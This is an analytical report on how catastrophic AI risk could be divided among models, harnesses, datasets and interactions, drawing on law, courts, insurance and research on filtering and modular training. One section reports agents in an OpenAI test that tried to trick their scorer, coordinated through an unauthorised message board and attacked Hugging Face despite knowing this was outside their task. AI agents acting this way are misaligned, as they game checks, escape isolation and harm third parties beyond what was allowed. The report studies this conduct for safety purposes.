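Banerjee and Raju chose all the important numbers in the example, including the probabilities that point to the dataset, so it can check that the steps fit together and the arithmetic works, but not whether CENTRY would identify the part at fault or whether the assistant's answer was wrong. They have run no experiments. They suggest that a proper test would deliberately damage one part, for instance by degrading the data, and see whether only that part's rating rose.

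Even in theory, CENTRY can tell the parts apart only if they affect behaviour in different ways. If bad data and a weak model produce the same kinds of mistake, no number of observations will separate them. Banerjee and Raju's formula, which assumes favourable conditions, shows that about 40 independent observations are enough to choose between two suspected parts with 95% confidence if a fault shifts the observed behaviour by one standard deviation of the ordinary noise.

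### What lawmakers ask developers to assess

Laws on advanced AI don't yet assign developers shares of a tolerable total risk. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 call for assessments of large-scale risks but largely leave the methods open.

SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, applies to risks that a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. The catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law sets no percentage for a material contribution. A model can plausibly contribute to an attack even if the attacker could have used a rival's model instead, so the ten interchangeable models that each add zero marginal risk could all fall within the definition.

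Two of the law's exceptions address attribution. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which matters when most of the danger comes from a harness. It also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not another company's chatbot. For information, at least, California's lawmakers chose a baseline close to what was available before AI.

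New York's legislature used the similar phrase "caused or materially enabled" in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. In both states the important question is whether a developer's contribution passes a threshold, which the developer can answer without knowing its share of the total risk.

The EU asks for more calculation in its Code of Practice, which gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a way to meet their duties on systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from those models' capabilities. Signatories agree to model how the harm could come about and to estimate how likely and severe it is. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and apply them to their own models,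 so the code does not limit the total risk from all companies together.

### How courts divide a harm

After a disaster, a court usually asks first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful act, a test called but-for causation. In most civil cases the claimant must show a probability above one half that it would not have. In the earlier example with A alone, the probability that A caused the catastrophe was at least two thirds, which exceeds that standard.

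But if A's developer was at fault only for a careless filter, a court would normally compare the actual world with one in which A had a proper filter, not one in which A never existed. The table of eight worlds has no row for A with a proper filter. Suppose a proper filter would have cut A's contribution from 2 points to 1.5. Then, even if A never prevents a catastrophe, only about one catastrophe in six would be due to the careless filter, and the claim might fail.

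The but-for test also clears both defendants when either one's act alone would have caused the harm, as in old American cases where two separate fires merged and burned down a house. Many American courts now ask instead whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

Courts then need to decide who pays. Under joint and several liability, when several defendants are responsible for a harm that can't be divided, the victims can collect the full damages from any one of them, and that defendant can then seek repayment from the others. Suppose a cyberattack causes $900 million in damage and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to A's developer, 30% to B's and 20% to the maker of the harness, which is bankrupt. These percentages measure fault and needn't match anyone's contribution to the risk. If each company owes only its own share, the victims receive $720 million. Under joint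 and several liability, they can recover all $900 million, and the two solvent companies cover the bankrupt company's $180 million share. Many US states have restricted this rule because a defendant with a small share of the fault can end up paying most of the damages.

Sometimes victims can't identify whose product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not trace the pills to a manufacturer, because many companies had sold the same drug decades earlier. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, unless that manufacturer could prove it had not made the pills. Victims of an attack that used an unidentified open-weight model would be in a similar position.

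Market share is a reasonable stand-in for causation when the products are identical. AI models differ in what they can do and how well their safeguards work, so the most popular model might be one that attackers rarely choose. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not identical and the companies had marketed them in different ways. An AI developer could make the same argument against it.

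### When an insurer's clients share a model

A court's award is worth little if the defendant can't pay it. A company with few assets may also take too little care, because it can lose no more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could cover such awards and make AI companies more careful. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gives him a professional interest in the answer. An insurer that would have to pay has reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse cover.

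Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else bears the loss. Critics add that insurers have sometimes priced risks too low to win customers, or accepted safety checks that were mere paperwork. Trout concludes that insurance could reduce catastrophic AI risk, but probably not without legislation. He prefers an insurance requirement that leads to one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), which would cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He also finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party liable, regardless of fault. This would avoid much of the argument about attribution, because everyone would know in advance who had to pay.

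Insurers of businesses that use AI have to consider how many clients depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the firms' failures are independent, the insurer will almost always have about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. But if all 1,000 firms use one model and a single faulty update would hit them all, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

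No client is riskier in the second case, and the average loss is the same. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of exposure to one event, and they already watch for it when many clients own buildings in the path of the same hurricane. For AI, an insurer would need to know which model each client depends on, including models inside software bought from someone else. It could then limit its total cover for firms that rely on any one model. That limit is also a risk budget, but the insurer measures it in money and bases it on how much it can afford to lose.

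### One fault and four measures

A hypothetical example shows why a single percentage can't serve all of these purposes. Two hundred firms use a model, M, to manage their records. Each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update destroys those records, costing each firm $5 million, or $1 billion in total. Without M, the firms would use a rival, N, which has a 0.8% yearly chance of an equally costly fault, independent of M's. One insurer covers 50 of the firms.

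| Who is asking | Useful measure | Answer for M |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator enforcing a limit | Annual chance that M causes the loss | 1% |
| A government deciding whether to allow M | Change in the annual chance when M replaces N | 0.2 points |
| A court, after M has failed | Chance that the firms would have escaped the loss with N | 99.2% |
| The insurer | Payout if M fails | $250 million |

M's developer can truthfully tell the government that its model adds only 0.2 points of risk, yet if M fails and a disaster follows a year later, the developer will almost certainly be the cause. After M has failed, the loss would have happened anyway only if N had failed in the same year. The insurer's figure depends on its clients. If it took on another 50 firms that use M, its possible payout would double to $500 million, although M would be no more likely to fail.

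The regulator can't set its limit by looking at M alone either. If it allows each model a 0.5% chance of causing the loss, M breaks the limit, but banning M would lower the risk only to 0.8%, because the firms would switch to N. The limit protects them only if the regulator also enforces it against N.

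## The case that the risk lies in interactions

Limits and shares for individual products make most sense when accidents happen because a product fails. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that in many serious accidents in complex systems, each part does what its designers intended, and the harm comes from how the parts affect one another. If the largest AI risks are like this, a list of shares leaves out the interactions that matter most.

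One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Investigators think its legs unfolded during the descent and jolted the touchdown sensors. The software treated the resulting signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as engineers knew they might, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention such false signals. A fault tree that listed only broken parts would have left this accident out.

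Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators, managers, operators and automatic controllers each impose constraints on the level below them and use feedback to check whether the constraints hold. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or too weak, or when the feedback doesn't reach the people who need it. She also distrusts the search for a root cause, because an investigator can always trace the causes one step further back, and where they stop often depends on whom people are ready to blame.

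This view still allows some attribution. An analyst who had thought of the lander's missing rule could have estimated how much adding it would lower the chance of a crash. But a missing rule doesn't appear on any list of components, so an analyst who starts from such a list will probably overlook it.

AI systems can interact in at least four ways. Their abilities may complement each other, they may share a fault, agents may spread goals or errors among themselves, and many small harms may weaken the institutions that would otherwise contain a large one. Some of these interactions make it impossible in principle to divide the risk among individual systems, while others only make each system's share hard to measure.

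### Models that are safe separately

In the critique of safety frameworks, Kasirzadeh warns that adversaries may combine models to cause harm even when each has tested as safe. One model might be very capable but refuse harmful requests, while another complies with every request but can't manage the difficult steps. Testing each model separately could miss the danger of using them together. The harness T is a simple example of risk that depends on interaction, since it adds none until it has a model to run.

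Several products can also exceed a danger threshold together without interacting. In the earlier example, ten releases each add 0.4 points, so each one's share is 0.4, and the example is not an argument against dividing the total. Division is disputed only when the total risk differs from the sum of the individual risks.

Even then, testers can estimate the risk from a pair of products by testing the pair. But they can't discover how much of the extra risk belongs to each product, and the Shapley value's equal split is only a convention. The practical obstacle is the number of combinations. Fifty products form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and attackers can try new ones after testing ends. Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators of how models interact, but warns against relying on them as the only safeguard because their results may not carry over to the real world.

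### Faults that models share

Suppose a company uses a second model to check the first, and each model misses 5% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, both miss the same request 0.25% of the time. If the misses have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.7, the chance that both fail is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)=0.0025+0.7\times0.0475\approx3.6\%.$$

That is 14 times as high, although neither model has become any worse.

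LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 LLMs that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies with different architectures.

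Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will appear to make the same error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar problem. It compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens, so even forecasters with no shared flaw would show a high correlation. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

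Copies of one model are a clearer case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested markets in which LLM agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. A market of ten agents running the same model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one agent achieved alone. In separate runs of the same model, the average error correlation was 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that $N$ correlated ones are worth is

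$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which gives about 1.4 for ten agents. As $N$ grows, it approaches $1/\rho$, so even a million agents would be worth fewer than 1.5.

People may still have good reasons to use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Kim and colleagues simulated a version of this with 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Comparing against random ranking overstates the problem, because most firms should turn down a weak applicant. But each firm always rejects three quarters of applicants,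 so it can't tell from its own rejections that the same people are being rejected everywhere.

Shared faults complicate attribution mostly because they are hard to measure. Reliability engineers can treat a shared fault as a separate event. In the two-model example, a shared fault that makes both models fail 3.55% of the time would account for nearly all of the 3.6% joint failure rate. Without it, both would fail together only about 0.02% of the time. The analyst could then assign the risk from the shared fault to its source, such as training data that both developers used. Finding the source is harder, and a correlation on exam questions is weak evidence about how often two safeguards would miss the same dangerous request.

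### Agents that influence one another

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, agents in the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack.

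According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Goals also spread among the agents. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from one another among four patterns that contributed to the incident.

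About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. We can't tell from these percentages whether either group would have attacked without the other. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because they could not run the internal model. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made errors that took some time to find.

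The risk is also hard to divide among the conditions behind the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. If the attack needed all three, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so each would have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1.

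The individual agent that started the message board may have mattered less than it seems. OpenAI had cleared an earlier board in early July while repairing the software that hosted it, and the agents built another within days. If that agent had not started the new board, another might well have.

The incident also fits Leveson's account of missing feedback. An internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

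Most of the remaining unknowns here can be defined but are hard to measure. OpenAI could in principle repeat the test with solvable tasks, fewer agents or only one of the two models, as researchers do with simulated groups, but it has since stopped running the internal model. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry, including into whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

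Economists are starting to study what happens when such agents work in finance. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a mathematical account of many agents that share a model and respond to each other. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own. When each agent's behaviour depends on the others, they write, harm becomes "a fixed point rather than a sum". Suppose that 2% of trading agents would make a harmful trade on their own, and that each percentage point of agents making it leads another 0.8% to copy them. The final proportion $h$ satisfies

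$$h=0.02+0.8h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{0.02}{1-0.8}=10\%.$$

Stopping the copying would remove 8 of the 10 points, and fixing the agents' own tendency would remove all 10. These reductions sum to 18, so they can't both be shares of the total. The result is also very sensitive to the estimate of copying. If that estimate were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the final proportion would be 20%.

Nagaraj and Lee also find that a problem dies out when agents have few connections, but can spread through much of the network once connections pass a threshold. Near that threshold, adding one connection might appear to cause a whole outbreak, even though the outbreak also needs the connections already there. Separating agents into groups can limit the spread, but it doesn't help against a fault in the model they all share. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe matching them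 to real deployments as the central open problem, so the paper is better evidence of how such a risk would behave than of how large it is.

### Slow erosion

Bengio and colleagues treat systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, as a separate category from malicious use and malfunctions. Some of these effects could contribute to a catastrophe without looking catastrophic themselves. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. In the "decisive" case, the cause is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. In the "accumulative" case, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until it can no longer recover from a shock.

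Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

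The cyberattack is the obvious cause, but a healthier society might have recovered from it. Without the attack, some other shock might have had the same result a few years later. An investigator who attributed the whole collapse to the model behind the attack would miss most of what made the collapse possible.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse might reach everywhere, but it doesn't show that survivors could never rebuild. Some critics think the accumulative case is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring and simulations. This is a good reason to study the risk, but it doesn't provide an overall estimate to divide.

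Kasirzadeh also compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together do serious damage. But emissions are comparatively easy to attribute, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Nobody has a similar unit for lost trust in elections, and much of that loss has nothing to do with AI.

A better index of trust would help, but the risk would still depend on the order of events, because institutions respond to them. Suppose that chatbots arrive first and their mistakes lead a government to build a competent regulator before autonomous agents arrive. The two products might then add 3 points of risk. If the agents arrive first and discredit the government, the same two products might add 6. There is therefore no single risk to enter in the table of eight worlds for "the world with both products". Even with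 perfect measurement, the analyst would have to specify the history as well as which products exist.

### Listing the interactions separately

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these points and reply that interactions are quantities too. An analyst can report them separately instead of forcing them into the products' shares. For two products, the interaction term is the risk they add together minus the risk each adds alone. For three products, it is whatever remains after subtracting all the single contributions and all the terms for pairs. In general, if $v(S)$ is the risk that a set of products $S$ adds, its term is

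$$m(S)=v(S)-\sum_{R\subsetneq S}m(R),$$

where the sum runs over every smaller set within $S$, and the empty set has a term of zero. The table applies this to the example of three products.

| Products | Calculation | Term, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| T | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | 2.5 − 2 − 2 | −1.5 |
| A with T | 5 − 2 − 0 | 3 |
| B with T | 4 − 2 − 0 | 2 |
| A, B and T | 6 − 7.5 | −1.5 |
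| Total | | 6 |

The last term is negative because A and B can also replace each other inside the harness. The overlap between them is 1.5 points without T and 3 points with it.

This list is more informative than three shares because it shows that the harness is harmless alone, that it becomes dangerous only when combined with a model, and that the models partly duplicate each other. Nobody has to decide how much of the 3 points from combining A with T belongs to each developer unless there is later a bill to divide.

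However, blocking an interaction can lower the total by less than the size of its term. The largest term is the 3 points for A with T, so a regulator might require A's developer to make sure that A doesn't work in the harness. This would remove that term and also the −1.5 for all three products. The total would fall by only 1.5 points, from 6 to 4.5, because attackers could still run B in the harness.

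Interaction terms also depend on the scale, as the shares in the ransomware example did. If one product alone doubles a risk of 1%, another alone triples it, and together they raise it to 6%, the interaction is 2 percentage points on an additive scale and zero on a multiplicative scale.

### Many sources and changing ones

A full list needs a term for every combination of products, so it grows as quickly as the Shapley calculation. Analysts could stop at pairs, which would leave 1,275 terms for fifty products, but this assumes that larger groups add little beyond their pairs. In the example, leaving out the term for all three products gives a total of 7.5 points instead of 6.

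The assumption works worst for the collective thresholds that worry Kasirzadeh. Suppose that any three or more of five products together add a total of 1 point of risk, while fewer than three add none. The terms for single products and pairs are all zero, so an analyst who stopped at pairs would find no risk. The full list has ten terms of +1 for the groups of three, five terms of −3 for the groups of four, and one term of +6 for all five products, which sum to 1. This list is correct but very hard to read. It is far more useful to say that any three of the five products are dangerous, and a regulator could act on that by limiting how many of them work together.

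The list is no better than the Shapley value at handling products whose effects depend on their history. Ten products have 1,024 possible combinations but more than 3.6 million orders of arrival, and the time between arrivals may also matter. An analyst could compare a few plausible histories, but the interaction terms might be quite different in others.

Products can also change each other. If B's developer trained it partly on A's outputs, the 2 points for B alone could mean either the risk from today's B after A is withdrawn or the risk from whatever the developer would have built if A had never existed. Testers could study today's B but not the alternative, because nobody has trained it.

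## What counts as a component of a general-purpose model

Every calculation so far has started from a list of parts, such as A, B and T. Engineers assessing a reactor can take that list from the plant's drawings. A coolant pump does one job, and operators have recorded the failures of many similar pumps. An engineer can test the pump on a bench or replace it without altering the valves beside it.

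A language model's weights are arranged in layers, and in most designs nearly all of them take part in processing every token, so the model doesn't divide neatly into components. The weights that help it finish a sentence about gardening also help it finish one about viruses, because both sentences need grammar and general knowledge. Abilities also tend to improve together, as Jackson and colleagues point out. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too, so an analyst can't safely treat the two abilities as independent. Ten estimated quantities form 45 pairs, any of which might be correlated.

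A longer list of parts isn't always better. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data could support very detailed risk models, and worried that extra detail would give a false sense of accuracy. A part is useful for attribution if somebody can change it while leaving the rest alone and can measure how the risk changes. Many parts of an AI system can be changed separately, at least roughly, but researchers have mostly measured the effects on test scores rather than on risk.

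### Families, checkpoints and fine-tuned variants

The largest candidate is the model family, a group of models that one company builds with similar data and methods and sells under one name. A company can withdraw a whole family from its own service, though it can't recall open weights that people have downloaded. The family is a sensible unit for assessing shared faults, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. But it is too coarse for a decision about one release, because it may include both a small model that runs on a phone and a large one that finds flaws in software. None of the risk models described so far gives a figure for a family.

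A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. It is the most precisely defined unit, because two people with the same file have the same model. A company can replace one checkpoint with another overnight, and testers can give both the same questions to see what each can do. Jackson and colleagues treat these capabilities as a source of risk rather than a risk in themselves. Product names are less precise, since a company may change the checkpoint behind a name several times a year.

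A developer makes a fine-tuned variant by training a checkpoint further on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it better at drafting legal documents. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the new skill isn't stored in a separate part of the model. Developers can instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

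Even removable adapters don't always combine well. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each of four subjects on top of a common model. Each adapter worked well alone, but performance generally fell when more than one was active. Adding up the adapters' separate results would therefore have overestimated their combined performance.

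Variants also overlap with the model they came from. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. If that is generally true, an analyst who assigns separate shares of the risk estimate to three variants of one model may count much of the same risk three times.

### One model in two harnesses

A harness is easy to change without changing the model's weights, and the effect can be very large. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features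 OpenAI designed for managing context (the text a model can take into account at one time).

Each score belongs to a model and a harness together, just as the 3 extra points of risk in the earlier example belonged to A with T. The 62.7% isn't the score of Astra alone, because a model needs some software around it to play at all, and the Standard harness is that software. The extra 37.2 points appeared when the harness changed, but the Provider Adapter harness would score nothing without a model inside it. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role.

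Solving puzzles is not dangerous, and nobody has shown how much a better harness would raise the probability of a catastrophe. But a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities in a plain harness could report a result far below what users later achieve. Jackson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assessing whole AI systems, including their tools, interfaces and harnesses. This gives a meaningful result for the system they assess, but it helps less when a developer sells access to a model and customers build harnesses the developer has never seen.

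Some safeguards are easier to separate from the model than others. A classifier that screens requests is a separate program, so a developer can replace it without changing the weights, and the same weights can run behind different classifiers for different customers. Testers can count how many dangerous requests it stops. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline such requests, changes the weights themselves, so there is no separate part to remove. With either safeguard, an analyst can convert a refusal rate into a reduction in risk only by estimating how many people make serious attempts and what they do when a request fails.

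### Taking material out of the training data

Datasets are one of the three parts to which Banerjee and Raju allocate risk. Deleting a document after training does not change the model, because the document has already influenced the weights. To measure the document's effect directly, researchers have to train another model without it.

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they filtered out documents related to biological threats. To find these documents, they used an LLM to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter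 differed only in the final phase, where it used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and kept about half of them. Even a version that used the classifier in both phases increased the computation by less than 1%.

The team then tested the models in two ways on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. In one test, the prompt listed four possible answers. In the other, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

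| Training data | Four options shown | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The share of the model's knowledge that appears to come from the documents the strong filter removed depends on the test format. Filtering eliminated all of the model's advantage over guessing when the answers were scored separately, but only about two fifths of it when the model could see the options. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at ruling out implausible answers, which a model can learn from any subject. The team had already dropped questions that other LLMs could answer from the options alone, and had found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.

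Filtering seems to reduce general ability only slightly. The weaker filter seems to have improved it, but nearly all of the gain came from one reading test, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. Differences of a point or two in the last column are therefore weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

The knowledge came back slowly, which is a stronger sign that the filter had removed it. If the filter had only hidden it, a little further training should have brought it back. The filtered models withstood training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models given safeguards only after training could withstand.

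Removing knowledge from a model's weights doesn't remove it from the whole system. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A harness with a search tool could supply such passages, so the filter's effect depends on the harness. The researchers argue, however, that a person with the same search tool could often read the passage directly, in which case the model might add little.

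Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that this sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can develop from almost any text. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering appears to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A dataset may therefore be a reasonable unit for estimating the risk that a model helps with a weapon, but a poor one for the risk that it sabotages its developer's research.

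### Smaller cuts and larger models

Filters that discard whole documents also discard the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject.

The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. Token filtering had no noticeable effect on subjects such as physics or history, but it slightly lowered biology scores. An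 analyst who credits the filter with the whole reduction in medical ability should also count this loss in biology.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though even the largest was tiny by current standards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open questions. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need more thorough filtering. They may also develop dangerous abilities from text that would pass every filter. As a harmless precedent, Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A list of the French documents in its training data would not have explained this ability.

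### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

With filtering, a developer needs a separate training run for every combination of subjects it wants to leave out. Some researchers are trying to avoid this by deciding in advance which part of the network will store knowledge of a subject. During training, a model predicts the next token, and the training software calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction. These changes are called gradients, and the software can apply them to some weights and discard the rest.

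Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used this method to separate biology from the rest of Wikipedia in a model with 254 million weights. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. The training then treated three kinds of article differently:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
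- A tenth of the other articles passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole network in the usual way.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model predicted biology text worse than two filtered models with the same general ability. Restoring its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the more strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after ordinary training. The method needed about 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

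The method can also tolerate missing labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to a reserved set of weights. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Once the reserved weights had specialised in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights. Leakage into the rest of the network shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

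Roland and colleagues added separate modules to the network instead of reserving existing weights. Their main model had 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. To express how much of a subject remained, they used a compute ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{\text{training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject equally well}}{\text{the ordinary model's full training}}.$$

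A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a lower ratio means more of the ability was lost. With complete labels, switching off a module removed about as much as filtering did. When half the training data had no labels, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because a filter misses every document without a label.

An operator can switch these modules on and off independently, which is their most useful property for attribution. Four modules give 16 combinations, and anyone with the model can run all of them, unlike the eight worlds in the example of A, B and T. Performance in virology stayed about the same whether or not the other modules were active, so the modules hardly interacted on this measure. They might still interact in causing harm, for instance if an attack needed both hacking skill and knowledge of viruses.

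Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion weights. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and the largest model gave an anomalous result for the subject they tried to keep. They don't know whether later training to follow instructions would blur the separation. They also warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Like Shilov and colleagues, they measured how well the models predicted text, which is only distantly related to the chance of an attack.

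*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach from knowledge to behaviour. It tests the approach in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models of up to 8 billion weights and in fine-tuning on models of up to 32 billion. The researchers believe these are the largest experiments of this type. Filtering seems weakest on behaviour, so the extension is important if it also works in much larger models.

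### Experts, attention heads and features

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Roland and colleagues note that ordinary routers don't reliably divide subjects such as chemistry and law between experts. Deleting one expert may therefore slightly damage many abilities without removing any of them.

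*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to separate hazardous knowledge from general knowledge in an existing model. During further training, hazardous text changes only a few chosen experts. General text runs with those experts switched off and changes only the others. Outside the experts, only the routers change. The researchers expect the hazardous knowledge already in the other experts to decay, after which a developer could remove the chosen experts.

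Other researchers use component attribution, in which they look for the parts of a trained network that produce a particular output. They switch off a part, or replace its activity with activity from a different prompt, and measure how the output changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

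Switching off the attention heads that copy the correct name led other heads to take over much of the copying. A test that removed only these backup heads would make them look unimportant, and a test that removed only the main heads would understate their importance. Removing only model A or only model B can understate that model's importance in the same way. The heads found for one kind of sentence may also help with other tasks, so finding them doesn't show that they have a separate purpose.

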